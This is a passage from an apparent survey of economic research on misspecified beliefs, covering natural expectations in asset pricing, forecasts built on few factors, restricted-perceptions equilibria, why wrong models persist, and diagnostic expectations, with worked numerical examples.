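To see how such forecasts would affect stock prices, Fuster and colleagues modelled an economy whose people can borrow abroad at a fixed interest rate and own a stock that pays dividends. They based the dividends on US business profits from 1947 to 2010. An AR(40) for profit growth, estimated on these data, implies that only about a third of a shock remains after ten years, whereas models with one or ten lags imply that the whole shock remains or grows. They treated the AR(40) as the true process and assumed that everyone in the economy forecasts using a model with fewer lags. They also assumed that people adjust their consumption slowly, out of habit.

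When profits rise unexpectedly, investors expect most of the rise to last, so they bid the stock price up too far. When profits later fall back, investors are surprised and the price falls. High prices and good news should therefore predict poor returns a few years later. The table compares five correlations in US data with the averages from simulations of the same length. "Later" means two to five years ahead for returns and two to six years ahead for consumption growth. Returns are in excess of the risk-free rate.

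| Correlation between | US data, 1929–2010 | Very few lags | 20 lags | All 40 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and later returns | −0.22 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Price–earnings ratio and later returns | −0.38 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Consumption growth and later returns | −0.30 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Price–earnings ratio and later consumption growth | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| Consumption growth and later consumption growth | −0.25 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.15 |

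If investors use all 40 lags, they have rational expectations and their returns are unpredictable. Models with 10 to 20 lags come closest to the data. They also roughly reproduce the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors earn on stocks, which averaged 7.4 per cent a year. Investors with short models think that a fall in profits will permanently reduce their wealth and consumption, so stocks seem very risky to them. With rational expectations, the premium in this economy would be only 0.1 per cent. Well-informed investors, if too few to affect prices, would hold more stock than everyone else and reduce their holdings after good news.

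Fuster and colleagues concede that the US data cannot reject rational expectations. Two of the five correlations differ significantly from zero predictability at the 10 per cent level, and none at the 5 per cent level. They also say they chose the AR(40) because it is plausible and interesting, not because the evidence for it is strong. Few of its coefficients beyond the tenth lag are statistically significant.

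People in the model miss the long-run reversal in profits because the record is too short to reveal it clearly. This is awkward for the theory because economists have the same record, and if it is that short, they cannot be confident that investors are wrong.

### What the discussants objected to

Two economists who discussed the paper questioned how natural its expectations are. Nagel (2012), in *Discussion of Natural Expectations, Macroeconomic Dynamics, and Asset Pricing*, pointed out that its investors know the parameters of their short model from the start. Fuster and colleagues estimated those parameters once, using data up to about 2010, and assumed that people used the same estimates throughout. An investor in 1950 would have had to estimate them from the data available by then. The bias therefore comes from a best-fitting simple model, but the paper doesn't model how people would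 learn it. Fuster and colleagues say that adding learning would complicate the analysis without changing the qualitative results.

Nagel also objected that the number of lags is a free parameter, which the paper informally chooses to match stock prices. He suggested that investors in the model should choose it using a criterion such as BIC. This could make the fit worse, because BIC always led to three lags or fewer in the simulated series, whereas the stock-price results are closest to the data with 10 to 20. Investors with very few lags overreact too much.

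His other objection was that investors in the model always expect the same return on stocks, while surveys show them expecting higher returns in good times. He thought the model could explain this if it had enough rational investors to affect prices. The rational investors would hold prices down in a boom, so the others, who expect the boom to last, would think stocks were cheap.

Discussing *Natural Expectations, Macroeconomic Dynamics, and Asset Pricing*, Gorodnichenko asked why people who use a simple model would be certain that it is true. Someone with doubts might save more as a precaution and react less to news. He also argued that modest improvements, such as adding a few moving-average terms, using several variables or correcting for small-sample bias, would help people detect the reversal. Fuster and colleagues had left models that combine autoregressive and moving-average terms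 out of their main simulation. They thought that including them was very unlikely to change the conclusion, and they believed that the more sophisticated methods were not widely used.

### Investors who can track only a few factors

*Model Complexity, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Vedolin, 2023) lets investors consider a wider range of models, including AR($k$) models. Investors can use the whole past and include moving-average terms, but they can summarise the past in only $k$ numbers. Formally, they believe that $k$ hidden factors drive the variable they want to forecast. They estimate how the factors evolve and how the variable depends on them, and by updating with Bayes' rule, they arrive at the best-fitting model of this size.

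If the true process has $n$ factors and $k$ is at least $n$, investors end up with rational expectations. If $k$ is smaller than $n$, their mistakes make returns predictable at some horizon. For investors with one factor, there is a simple formula. Let $\xi_h$ be the true *autocorrelation* at horizon $h$, which is the correlation between the variable's values $h$ periods apart. Suppose that the price of an asset equals its current payout plus $\delta$ times the price that investors expect next period. If the payout is one unit higher today, the excess return $h$ periods ahead changes on average by

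$$\beta_h=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta\xi_1}\,\big(\xi_h-\xi_1\xi_{h-1}\big).$$

Investors who use a one-factor model believe the autocorrelation shrinks by the same proportion, $\xi_1$, every period. If it does, the term in brackets is zero and returns are unpredictable. If it shrinks more slowly at some horizon, investors are too pessimistic about how long a high payout will last, and later returns are high. If it shrinks faster, they are too optimistic and later returns are low.

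For the firm with two lags, the first three autocorrelations of profits are 0.857, 0.629 and 0.411. With $\delta=0.95$, a profit one unit above average predicts no change in the next return, but it predicts that returns will be 0.54 lower two periods ahead and 0.65 lower three periods ahead. It does not predict the next return because investors use only the current profit, and the best fit makes their one-period forecast errors uncorrelated with it. Profits oscillate slightly as they return to their average, so the sign of $\beta_h$ changes about every ten periods, but the effect is tiny by the first change.

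Molavi and colleagues applied the formula to currencies. If foreign deposits pay more interest than dollar deposits, standard theory implies that the foreign currency should on average lose enough value to cancel the advantage. In monthly data for seven currencies from 1985 to 2021, a high foreign interest rate instead predicted positive excess returns over the next three years or so, and negative ones between four and seven years ahead. Economists had struggled to explain both patterns together.

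The formula uses only the autocorrelations of the difference in interest rates, not exchange-rate data. It implies positive excess returns up to 28 months ahead and negative ones after that, much like the observed pattern. It does not match the size of the effects, and Molavi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to leaving out compensation for risk. An earlier version of the paper (2021) also used the approach to explain why stock returns tend to continue in the short run and reverse later.

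The result again depends heavily on one chosen number, here the number of factors in investors' models. When Molavi and colleagues allowed more factors, the predictable returns mostly disappeared. The explanation therefore requires currency traders to use about the simplest model possible. Correctly predicting the signs at two different horizons is still better evidence than matching a single correlation would be, because nobody chose the autocorrelations to fit the returns.

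### Too few states for a whole economy

In a macroeconomic model, people have to forecast many variables at once. Molavi (2023), in *Simple Models and Biased Forecasts*, assumes that they do so with at most $d$ *hidden states*, numbers that they never observe directly but use to sum up the condition of the economy. If $y_t$ is the list of variables they observe and $z_t$ the list of $d$ states, their model is

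$$z_t=Az_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad y_t=B'z_t+v_t,$$

where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are normally distributed noise. People are free to choose the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the variances of the noise, and they settle on the values that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence per period. Unlike the investors with $k$ factors, they allow for noise that affects the observed variables without affecting the states.

Suppose someone with one state observes two unrelated AR(1) variables, the first with a coefficient of 0.9 and the second with a coefficient of 0.5. If she treats each value of a variable with coefficient $\phi$ as an independent draw, her divergence rises by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^2)$. This is 0.83 for the first variable and 0.14 for the second, so she uses her one state to track the first. She forecasts the first as well as an informed person would, but always expects the second to return to its average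 immediately. The result would be the same if the second variable fluctuated a hundred times as much, because the divergence depends on the size of her errors relative to the variable's own variation.

Molavi calls this *persistence bias*. People whose models have $d$ states respond only to the $d$ most persistent components of what they observe. They tend to overestimate how long changes in the most persistent component will last and underestimate how long changes in the least persistent one will last. The same person can therefore extrapolate too much from one variable and too little from another, which may help explain why surveys of forecasters have found both errors.

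Persistence bias affects decisions that depend on the future. If people respond only to slow-moving variables, their decisions also change slowly. If everyone uses a one-state model, they all track the same component. Decisions that depend only on forecasts are then perfectly correlated, even between people with different aims. An economist studying these decisions would find that a single shock seemed to drive them all, however many shocks hit the economy.

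Macroeconomists have long had trouble producing enough persistence and comovement with rational expectations, and they often add assumptions such as habits to get them. Molavi tried people with one state in three standard models instead:

- In a model where changes in productivity cause business cycles, the most persistent variable is the stock of capital, which grows slowly after productivity improves. People base their consumption on it, so consumption also rises slowly, as if they had habits.
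- In a model of job search, firms track unemployment. If more workers lose their jobs, unemployment rises, firms become pessimistic and they advertise fewer vacancies. With rational expectations, vacancies rise with unemployment after such a shock, contrary to the data.
- In a model with prices that adjust slowly, a promise by the central bank to keep interest rates low has an implausibly large effect under rational expectations, and the effect grows quickly with the length of the promise. Economists call this the *forward-guidance puzzle*. With one state, the effect is smaller and hardly depends on the length.

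Molavi's 2024 revision uses a single model, the new neoclassical synthesis, that combines elements of these theories. The model fits the data much better with simple forecasts than with rational expectations. Simple forecasts also resolve both the forward-guidance puzzle and the Barro–King puzzle, the difficulty of explaining why consumption, investment and employment rise together when productivity is not the cause.

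Molavi derives the results on persistence with one state by assuming either that autocorrelations die out quickly enough or that people consider only models in which the latest observation contains everything useful for forecasting. With more states, he makes the second assumption and adds a symmetry condition on the data. The perfect correlation also requires decisions to depend only on the future, whereas most real decisions also depend on present conditions.

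### When forecasts change what people forecast

The simple formula for stock and currency returns assumed that people's forecasts do not affect the variable they forecast. In a whole economy, forecasts affect decisions and therefore the data to which people fit their models. The economists Margaret Bray and Nathan Savin studied this problem in the 1980s. In a *restricted-perceptions equilibrium*, people forecast with the model of a limited type that best fits the data, and their forecasts help produce those data.

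Suppose that firms set prices partly on the basis of what they expected the average price to be. The average price, measured from its long-run level, is

$$p_t=0.8\,\hat p_t+c_t,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the forecast that firms made last period and $c_t$ is a cost that follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5. Firms ignore the cost when they forecast, and use only the last price: $\hat p_t=b\,p_{t-1}$. Prices then follow an AR(2), and the best-fitting coefficient for one lag is

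$$\frac{0.8b+0.5}{1+0.4b}.$$

If firms begin with $b=0.5$, which equals the persistence of costs, the coefficient that best fits the data they produce is 0.75. Once they adopt 0.75, prices become more persistent and the best fit rises to about 0.85. It keeps rising until it settles at 0.896, where the coefficient firms use is also the one that best fits their data.

If firms forecast from costs and had rational expectations, the correlation would be 0.71 between neighbouring prices and 0.04 between prices five periods apart. In the restricted-perceptions equilibrium, the correlation between prices five periods apart is 0.32, so firms' own forecasts create much of the persistence they think they have discovered. Their forecast errors are uncorrelated with the last price, so they would have to look at costs to notice anything wrong.

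This equilibrium has the same structure as Berk–Nash equilibrium, except that no single firm noticeably affects the data. Molavi observes that several concepts in economics use the best-fitting model in a restricted set. They include restricted-perceptions equilibrium, natural expectations and his own *constrained-rational-expectations equilibrium* of 2019, which allows more general restrictions than a short list of lags or variables.

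Policy can determine whether the restriction matters. In Molavi's model with slow-moving prices, a central bank can keep inflation at its target and output at its efficient level even if people's models have only one state, as long as no shocks to firms' costs or profit margins push prices up. Stable inflation makes the economy simple enough for those models to be correct. Similarly, constant expectations made the mistaken theory of Sargent's central bank harmless.

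Limited forecasts can even help an economy have an equilibrium. Some models in which interest rates cannot fall below zero have no rational-expectations equilibrium after a bad enough shock. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) studies a restricted-perceptions equilibrium in such a model and shows that a condition on people's rationality that guarantees an equilibrium also removes the forward-guidance puzzle.

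### Switching between simple models

People may also replace a simple model that forecasts badly with another simple model. In *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts*, Hong, Stein and Yu (2007) study investors who forecast with only one variable at a time, although several matter. If their current model does badly for a while, they switch to another one-variable model that would have done better over the same period.

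Suppose a company's dividend next year will be $A+B$ plus noise, where $A$ measures demand for its products and $B$ its efficiency, and the two are unrelated. Currently $A$ is 2 and $B$ is −1, so the best forecast is 1. Investors who look only at demand forecast 2. After several disappointing dividends, they decide that efficiency matters instead, and their forecast drops to −1. They have gone from being too optimistic to being too pessimistic, and the share price collapses even though neither demand nor efficiency has changed.

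When investors switch from watching one variable to another, the share prices of companies that looked best on the first variable can fall the most. Hong and colleagues used this to predict when the difference in returns between cheap and expensive stocks will be large, when prices will be volatile, and when large falls will be more likely than large rises. They confirmed several of these predictions in stock-market data.

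A Bayesian who considered the same two models would settle on the one that fitted better. If they fitted equally well, she would switch between them less and less often as she gathered more data. Investors who judge a model by its recent forecasts can keep switching at the same rate forever, because they always treat a run of bad luck as a reason to change. Neither the Bayesian nor these investors would try a model that includes both variables.

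## Why the wrong model is not abandoned

Unlike investors who switch between one-variable models, the saver, the job seeker and Nyarko's monopolist never notice when their model forecasts badly, even though each could collect endless data that it fits poorly. One would expect them to realise eventually that something was wrong and look for a better model.

Economists have four main explanations for why people keep a wrong model. A person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot come to believe a possibility she has ruled out. She may ignore the data that would correct her. She may compare her model with a better one and still keep it. Or the wrong model may survive because the people who use it do well. How convincing each explanation is depends on how much data people have, how easily they can think of alternatives and how much they lose from their mistakes.

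### Possibilities with no weight

A person who has ruled out the possibility that a coin is fair will never consider it, whatever tosses she sees. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020) point out in *Which misspecifications persist?* that, for the same reason, a purely Bayesian agent keeps every misspecification for ever, even when her observations are nearly impossible under every probability law she considers.

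The monopolist keeps his wrong model only because he gives the true demand line zero prior probability. Under his best-fitting line, a shortfall as large as the one he usually sees at the high price should occur less than once in half a million tries. If he had initially given the true line one chance in a million, the log odds in its favour would grow by an average of 0.52 per period in his steady state, enough to offset the low starting odds in about 27 periods.

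People leave things out of their models because nobody can list every way the world might work. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought Bayesian reasoning sensibly described people only in "modest little worlds". But people do sometimes change models. Astronomers gave up the Ptolemaic system, and economists add variables to their regressions when the old ones fail. Bayes' rule explains why someone who considers only one model keeps it, but not why she fails to think of another, so it is a weak explanation whenever an alternative is easy to imagine.

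### Data that seem irrelevant

A person who believes something does not matter has little reason to record it. Joshua Schwartzstein has studied how such selective attention can allow a false belief to persist, and he developed the idea further with Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch and Matthew Rabin in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2020).

The instructor who misjudges praise illustrates this. Suppose that performances average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that he praises every score above 70. Praised students score 78 on average the first time and 70 the second, so he sees an average fall of 8 points after praise and a similar rise after criticism. He needs only these two average changes to choose between praise and criticism. To find his mistake, he would have to compare praised students with each other. Those who first scored 90 fall by 20 points on average, while those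 who scored 75 fall by only 5. But he doesn't keep the first scores, because he thinks they don't affect the change. Another thousand students would not help him, because he would reduce their scores to the same two averages.

This explanation therefore holds even when data are plentiful, but only if the person is right about whatever she does watch. As Fudenberg and Lanzani describe the account by Gagnon-Bartsch and his colleagues, someone who is wrong about the probability of an event she considers relevant may switch to a model that includes the truth. The monopolist watches his sales at each price because his income depends on them, so inattention cannot explain his error. Inattention could explain the saver's error, because she believes her urge to spend is unrelated to her returns and so has no reason to remember how strong it was in the year she invested. Without that record, the only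 sign that her model is wrong is that her income varies slightly more than she expects.

### Comparing models and keeping the wrong one

Ba studies a person who pays attention to all her data and is willing to change her mind. She uses one model at a time but keeps a rival in view. In each period she does three things:

1. She calculates how probable each model makes her whole record, averaging over its parameter values with their prior weights.
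2. She switches to the rival if it makes the record more than $\alpha$ times as probable as her current model does.
3. She updates her beliefs within the model she is now using, and takes the action that looks best under it.

If the current model has prior $\mu_0$ and laws $q_\theta$, and the rival has prior $\mu_0'$ and laws $q'_{\theta'}$, the ratio she calculates, called the *Bayes factor*, is

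$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_0'(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{t}q'_{\theta'}(y_i\mid a_i)}{\sum_{\theta}\mu_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}q_{\theta}(y_i\mid a_i)}.$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is greater than 1 and measures her reluctance to switch. She returns to her old model if the ratio later falls below $1/\alpha$. Ba notes that statisticians have recommended a ratio of 20 as the standard for strong evidence.

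A model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive probability that the person eventually uses it for ever. It is *globally robust* if it persists against every possible rival, including the truth. Ba proves that a model can be globally robust, given a suitable prior, exactly when a person who used it alone could settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which she is right about the results of everything she does. The threshold does not affect which models qualify, because if the truth fits even slightly better for ever, its advantage accumulates until it passes any threshold.

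Ba illustrates the result with an artist who is wrong about his talent. His sales average $(a+b)\omega$, where $a$ is his effort, $b$ his talent and $\omega$ the demand for art. Effort can be 0, 1 or 2 and costs $a(a+0.5)$. His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1, which earns him 2.5 on average after subtracting the cost of effort.

Suppose first that he is sure his talent is 2. Like Ghosh's overconfident agent, he blames his circumstances for disappointing results and cuts his effort, in this case to zero. He then sells 2, concludes that demand is 1, and still prefers to make no effort. His sales match his expectations exactly, so a rival model with the correct talent fits them no better. He earns 2 instead of 2.5, and he cannot detect this loss of a fifth from his data.

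If he is sure his talent is 0, he concludes from his sales at an effort of 1 that demand is 4, so an effort of 2 looks best. At an effort of 2 he concludes that demand is 3, so an effort of 1 looks best again. No single level of demand explains his sales at both efforts. If he considers every level of demand and the noise in his sales is normal with a variance of one, he will choose the higher effort a fifth of the time. The log-likelihood of the true model then rises by 0.2 per period relative to his own, so the likelihood ratio passes a threshold of 20 after about 15 periods and a threshold of a million after about 70. Underconfidence therefore tends to correct itself in this example, while overconfidence can last.

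Independent evidence about his talent can lead the overconfident artist to abandon his wrong model. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a worker also receives performance reviews that depend only on his ability. He believes his ability is 2 when it is 1, so he expects reviews to average 4, but they average 1. Two reviews would usually be enough for the true model to pass a switching threshold of 20. In the same version, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so never see how it performs, while extremely optimistic ones trade and learn.

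### Why a simple wrong model can win

A self-confirming equilibrium gives a model the chance to persist, but the person must reach it before a rival tempts her away. This is where her prior matters. Suppose that she succeeds at a task half the time, and her model allows a success rate of 0.5, with prior weight $p$, or 0.3. Her rival is the truth alone. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the ratio in favour of the rival is

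$$\lambda_t=\frac{0.5^{\,S+F}}{p\,0.5^{\,S+F}+(1-p)\,0.3^S\,0.7^F}\;\leq\;\frac1p .$$

As she learns that her success rate is not 0.3, the ratio approaches $1/p$. She therefore never switches if $p\geq1/\alpha$ and is certain to switch otherwise. Her model is correct in either case. If she switches, it is only because the model's prior put some weight on the false rate of 0.3.

Ba shows that the same bound applies when actions affect the data, under conditions that keep a person from getting stuck with uninformative actions. A model is globally robust if and only if its prior assigns a probability of at least $1/\alpha$ to parameter values that support suitable self-confirming equilibria. A wrong model can meet this condition more easily than a correct one if it has few parameter values and each supports such an equilibrium.

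In Ba's example, a reader chooses between a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing news outlet. Half of all real stories favour the left. The left-wing outlet selects its stories so that 60 per cent favour the left, and the right-wing outlet selects its stories so that 40 per cent do. The correct model allows for a left-leaning, a balanced or a right-leaning world, and accounts for the outlets' bias. The simple model leaves out the balanced world and underestimates the bias.

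| Share of stories favouring the left | Truth | Simple model, left-leaning world | Simple model, right-leaning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing outlet | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Neutral outlet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right-wing outlet | 40% | 50% | 40% |

A reader with the simple model who believes the world leans left prefers the left-wing outlet, which shows her exactly what she expects. If she believes it leans right, she likewise prefers the right-wing outlet. Both of her possible beliefs can therefore sustain themselves, and her model is globally robust whatever her prior.

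Take a reader who starts with the correct model and gives each of its three worlds equal weight. If she reads the neutral outlet for long enough, she learns that the world is balanced. The ratio in favour of the simple model then approaches 3, because both models predict the neutral outlet's stories correctly but only a third of the correct model's prior weight was on the balanced world. If her threshold is below 3, she may switch to the simple model and stay there, reading one partisan outlet for ever. Which outlet she reads depends on chance, so readers who start out alike can end up polarised.

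This happens only when the threshold is low. A reader who demanded a ratio of 20 could safely keep the correct model as long as she gave the balanced world a prior weight of at least 5 per cent. Persistence is also a weak property, since a model needs only some chance of lasting, however small. Ba shows that a suitably chosen rival can replace even the true law with positive probability.

### How long the truth takes to win

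Most of the biases described so far are not self-confirming, so a person who compared her model with the truth would eventually drop it. The table shows how long this would take for four people whose behaviour has settled down, using a threshold of 20 and assuming that the rival model is the true law. It would take longer if the rival had unknown parameters of its own.

| Person | Log-likelihood the truth gains per period | Periods to reach 20 to 1 at that rate | Cost of the mistake |
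|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0.52 | 6 | 2% of revenue |
| Saver who remembers her urges | 0.12 | 24 | 0.7% of spending |
| Job seeker | 0.002 | about 1,400 | 0.3% of earnings |
| Buyer who always offers 0.2 | 0 | never | 11% of profit |

The monopolist's error is not credible once he can think of a steeper demand line. The saver would need a large part of her working life to discover hers. The job seeker sees useful data only when she is out of work, and the difference between an offer rate of 40 per cent and one of 28 per cent is hard to detect in a short record. If her periods are months, she would need more than a century to detect it. With enough data she would therefore reject her model in theory, but probably not in practice. The buyer loses the largest share of what she could earn, and she is the only one of the four who can never discover her mistake from her own purchases.

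A person who worries that her model is wrong but has no specific alternative in mind would not necessarily do better, because in Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) the worry fades when the model explains past observations well. Ba's agent does not experiment to find out which model is right. Ba conjectures that fewer wrong models would survive if the agent experimented and became more patient.

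### More rivals, and other ways of comparing them

Ba proves that a model which fails against the truth also fails against some rival very close to it. If the model never reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, shifting all its predictions slightly towards the truth gives a rival that fits better. A person is less likely to abandon her model if she considers only rivals of a certain type. The analyst who always relates sales to her own firm's price alone already has the best line of that kind, so no other such line will fit better.

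Considering many rival models can lead a person away from the truth, because one of the wrong models may fit the early data well by luck. Suppose a person starts with the true model, in which ten outcomes are equally likely, and considers ten rivals, each of which makes a different outcome almost certain. After a single observation, one rival has a likelihood about nine or ten times that of the true model. With a threshold of 5, she switches to it. In Ba's example, she then takes a costly precaution against a bad outcome whose probability she now overestimates. All the models make the same predictions when she takes the precaution, so she never learns that her original model was correct.

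The remedy is to demand more evidence. For a person who knows the truth, the chance that a given rival ever looks $\alpha$ times as good is at most $1/\alpha$. With $K$ rivals, the chance that at least one does is at most $K/\alpha$, which is below 1 if $\alpha$ is greater than $K$. Ba's main result then still holds, for both wrong and correct models.

The result also depends on averaging over parameter values. In the *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025), the agent judges each model only by its best-fitting parameter value. A rival that includes her current model and many more laws can never fit worse, and it can always fit the random noise in her data a little better. Its advantage eventually exceeds any threshold for switching, and she never switches back. If there is no limit on how flexible rivals can be, no model is globally robust under this rule, not even the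 true one. Simple models outlast complicated ones only if people penalise complexity, as they do under Ba's main rule.

### Models that survive because they pay

People may also copy whoever is doing well, without comparing how well models fit the data. Fudenberg and Lanzani study a large population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. When everyone shares a model, the steady states are Berk–Nash equilibria. They then study what happens if a few people, called *mutants*, start to consider a larger set of possibilities.

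Mutants, who hold a larger model, can upset an equilibrium in two ways. They may find a better action and become more common, or they may do no better themselves but produce data that lead everyone else to a better action. Neither happens if the larger model explains the existing data no better, so a self-confirming equilibrium resists every mutation.

One of their examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10, like Nyarko's monopolist. With the monopolist's numbers, one seller in 36 charges 10 in equilibrium, and average revenue is $66\tfrac23$. Now suppose a few sellers consider intercepts of up to 40.3 instead of 40. Their best-fitting slope is 3.43, closer to the true slope of 4. They expect revenue of about 67 at the low price and 60 at the high price, so they always charge 2, earn 68 and become more common. If they took over completely, only about one in 58 of them would charge 10. A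 series of small improvements like this could lead the population most of the way to the truth.

A model that fits the data better can lead to worse decisions. When the ticket on a fair coin cost 55 cents, the learner lost money with the better-fitting belief and would have lost nothing with the worse-fitting one. In a population facing that bet, selection by payoffs would preserve the worse-fitting model.

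Fudenberg and Lanzani show that small mutations never upset a uniformly strict equilibrium, because a slight change in belief leaves the best action unchanged. Dropping a whole assumption, such as the independence of price and quality, can upset it. But people who drop one assumption and keep other wrong ones may overcorrect and do worse than before, and then the equilibrium survives. Varied behaviour makes such errors easier to correct. Mutants who allow for a link between price and quality cannot estimate it if every buyer offers 0.2, but the link shows up in pooled data if buyers have different tastes and make different offers. Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a wrong model.

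When people make decisions alone, mistakes that cause large losses weaken this defence, provided that some mutant finds a better action. A wrong model is more likely to survive when its mistakes do little harm. For example, a saver who would give up only 0.7 per cent of her spending to correct her error is unlikely to do noticeably worse than her neighbours.

In games, a wrong model can be an advantage because it changes how other people behave. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) call a model stable against a new model if its users earn at least as much on average as the new model's users when the newcomers are rare. They show that people with correct models can earn less than newcomers with an "illusion of control", who believe that only their own actions affect the outcome.

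A duopoly shows how a wrong model can survive. Suppose that two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two informed firms each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose that one firm is a newcomer who believes that the price depends only on its own output and falls by 0.5 for every unit it produces. It estimates the price at zero output from its data. An informed opponent cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the newcomer produces, so the price does fall by 0.5, as the newcomer expects. The newcomer concludes that the price is 6 minus half its own output, so it produces 6 and earns 18, while its opponent produces 3 and earns 9.

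The newcomer's model also lets it adjust its output to different markets. If the price were 36 minus total output, the newcomer would produce 18 and earn 162, while two informed firms would earn 144 each. If the two markets are equally common, the newcomer averages 90 and informed firms average 80. A firm that produced the same amount in both markets could average at most 72. He and Libgober give a condition on the games under which a newcomer with a wrong model can beat informed players only if it learns from data rather than holding a single fixed belief.

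In this duopoly, the illusion raises a firm's profit only while few firms have it. If nearly all firms had it, they would mostly face each other in the smaller market, produce 4.8 and earn 11.5. An informed firm among them would produce 3.6 and earn 13. He and Libgober find that a wrong model can also do badly while it is rare but well once it is common, because what its users learn depends on whom they meet.

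### When a simple model is the better choice

With little data, a person may do better with a model she knows is too simple. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun describe how researchers choose between strong assumptions, which give a precise estimate that may be heavily biased, and weaker ones, which give a more robust estimate that varies more from sample to sample.

The analyst who ignores her rival's price faces the same choice. She underestimates the effect of her own firm's price by 0.8 units per dollar, however much data she has. Including the rival's price would remove the bias, but the two prices move together so closely that their effects would be hard to separate. Suppose her firm's price has a standard deviation of \$1, the rival's price departs from its usual relationship to her firm's price by 20 cents, and other influences on sales have a standard deviation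 of 2 units. Her typical error in estimating the effect of her firm's price is then roughly as follows.

| Weeks of data | Ignoring the rival's price | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

In general, leaving out a variable with effect $\gamma$ gives a smaller expected squared error when there are fewer than about $\sigma^2/(\gamma^2v)$ observations, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $v$ is the part of the omitted variable's variance that the included variable does not explain. In the example, this threshold is $4/0.04=100$ observations. The information criteria that favour short forecasting models weigh fit against complexity in a similar way.

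A simple model can also make its user more confident. In *Competing Models* (2022), José Luis Montiel Olea, Pietro Ortoleva, Mallesh Pai and Andrea Prat consider people who see the same data but predict with different variables, and ask who expects to make the smallest errors. That person would bid the most in an auction for an asset whose value depends on good predictions. Ba, describing their work, notes a trade-off between how well a model fits and how precise its estimates are. The highest bidder tends to have a simple model when there is little data. With plenty of data, the highest bidder's model generally includes every variable that matters, though it may also include some that don't.

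This case for simplicity weakens as data accumulate. An analyst who ignored the rival's price for this reason would add it after about 100 weeks. Until then, she would use the simple model without believing it. Armstrong and colleagues show that if she could put a limit on the simple model's bias, she would do better still with an estimate between that model's and the fuller model's.

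## Assumed biases and biases produced by learning

Economists studying how people's errors affect prices or savings may not need to explain where the errors come from. They can assume a bias, as many behavioural economists do.

### Writing the bias in

A leading example is Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer's theory of *diagnostic expectations*, which builds on work by Kahneman and Tversky on how people judge what is typical. People overestimate the share of Irish people with red hair, for instance, because red hair is rarer elsewhere. A forecaster with diagnostic expectations makes the same mistake about the future by overestimating the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely.

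Let $f_t(x)$ be the true probability density of next period's outcome given everything she knows today, and $\bar f_t(x)$ the density if today had brought no news. Her belief is proportional to

$$f_t(x)\left[\frac{f_t(x)}{\bar f_t(x)}\right]^{\theta}.$$

If both densities are normal with the same variance, the formula shifts only her average forecast, which becomes

$$E^\theta_t[x_{t+1}]=E_t[x_{t+1}]+\theta\,\big(E_t[x_{t+1}]-E_{t-1}[x_{t+1}]\big).$$

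She takes the rational forecast and adds $\theta$ times the change that the news justifies. The distortion parameter $\theta$ is zero under rational expectations and positive if she overreacts. Suppose she expected 2 per cent inflation yesterday, and today's news should raise her forecast to 3 per cent. With $\theta=0.5$, she forecasts 3.5 per cent. If no more news arrives, her forecast for the same date falls back to 3 per cent tomorrow.

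When the firm's profits jump by one, a diagnostic forecaster with $\theta=0.5$ expects them to be 1.80 above average one period later instead of 1.20, and 0.03 above average eight periods later instead of 0.02. Her error is largest at first and fades with the effect of the news, whereas the analyst who used one lag too few made forecasts that started too low and ended too high.

In a 1998 model of investor sentiment, Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny instead place the bias in investors' beliefs about how earnings change. A company's earnings follow a random walk, so a rise is equally likely to be followed by another rise or a fall. Investors think that earnings are always in one of two regimes. Changes tend to reverse in the first and continue in the second. Suppose they believe that a change continues with probability 1/3 in the reversing regime and 3/4 in the trending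 regime. They also believe that each period the reversing regime switches to the trending regime with probability 0.1, and the trending regime switches back with probability 0.3.

Under these beliefs, earnings are in the reversing regime 75 per cent of the time. An investor who starts from that figure and sees one rise puts the chance of another at 44 per cent. Her estimate is 48 per cent after two rises in a row, 51 after three and 53 after four. The true chance is always 50 per cent, so she reacts too little to a single piece of good news and too much to a long run of it.

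This investor uses Bayes' rule correctly to judge which regime she is in, but she never asks whether the regimes exist. If she could estimate the two continuation probabilities from a long record, she would find that both are one half, and her bias would disappear. So although she is a Bayesian with a wrong model, her bias is assumed, because Barberis and his colleagues fixed the probabilities that produce it.

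### What the shortcut offers

Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, compare the merits of the two approaches. A formula for biased updating is easy to connect to the psychological error behind it, such as counting the same evidence twice, and researchers can estimate it from people's stated beliefs. A misspecified model is harder to connect to a particular error, and harder to measure, because it consists of the probabilities a person attaches to everything she might see.

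In a typical experiment, the subject knows that 70 per cent of the balls in urn A are red, against 30 per cent in urn B. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a red ball from it and asks how likely it is that the urn is A. Bayes' rule gives 70 per cent. Researchers often summarise the answers with a rule that has two parameters:

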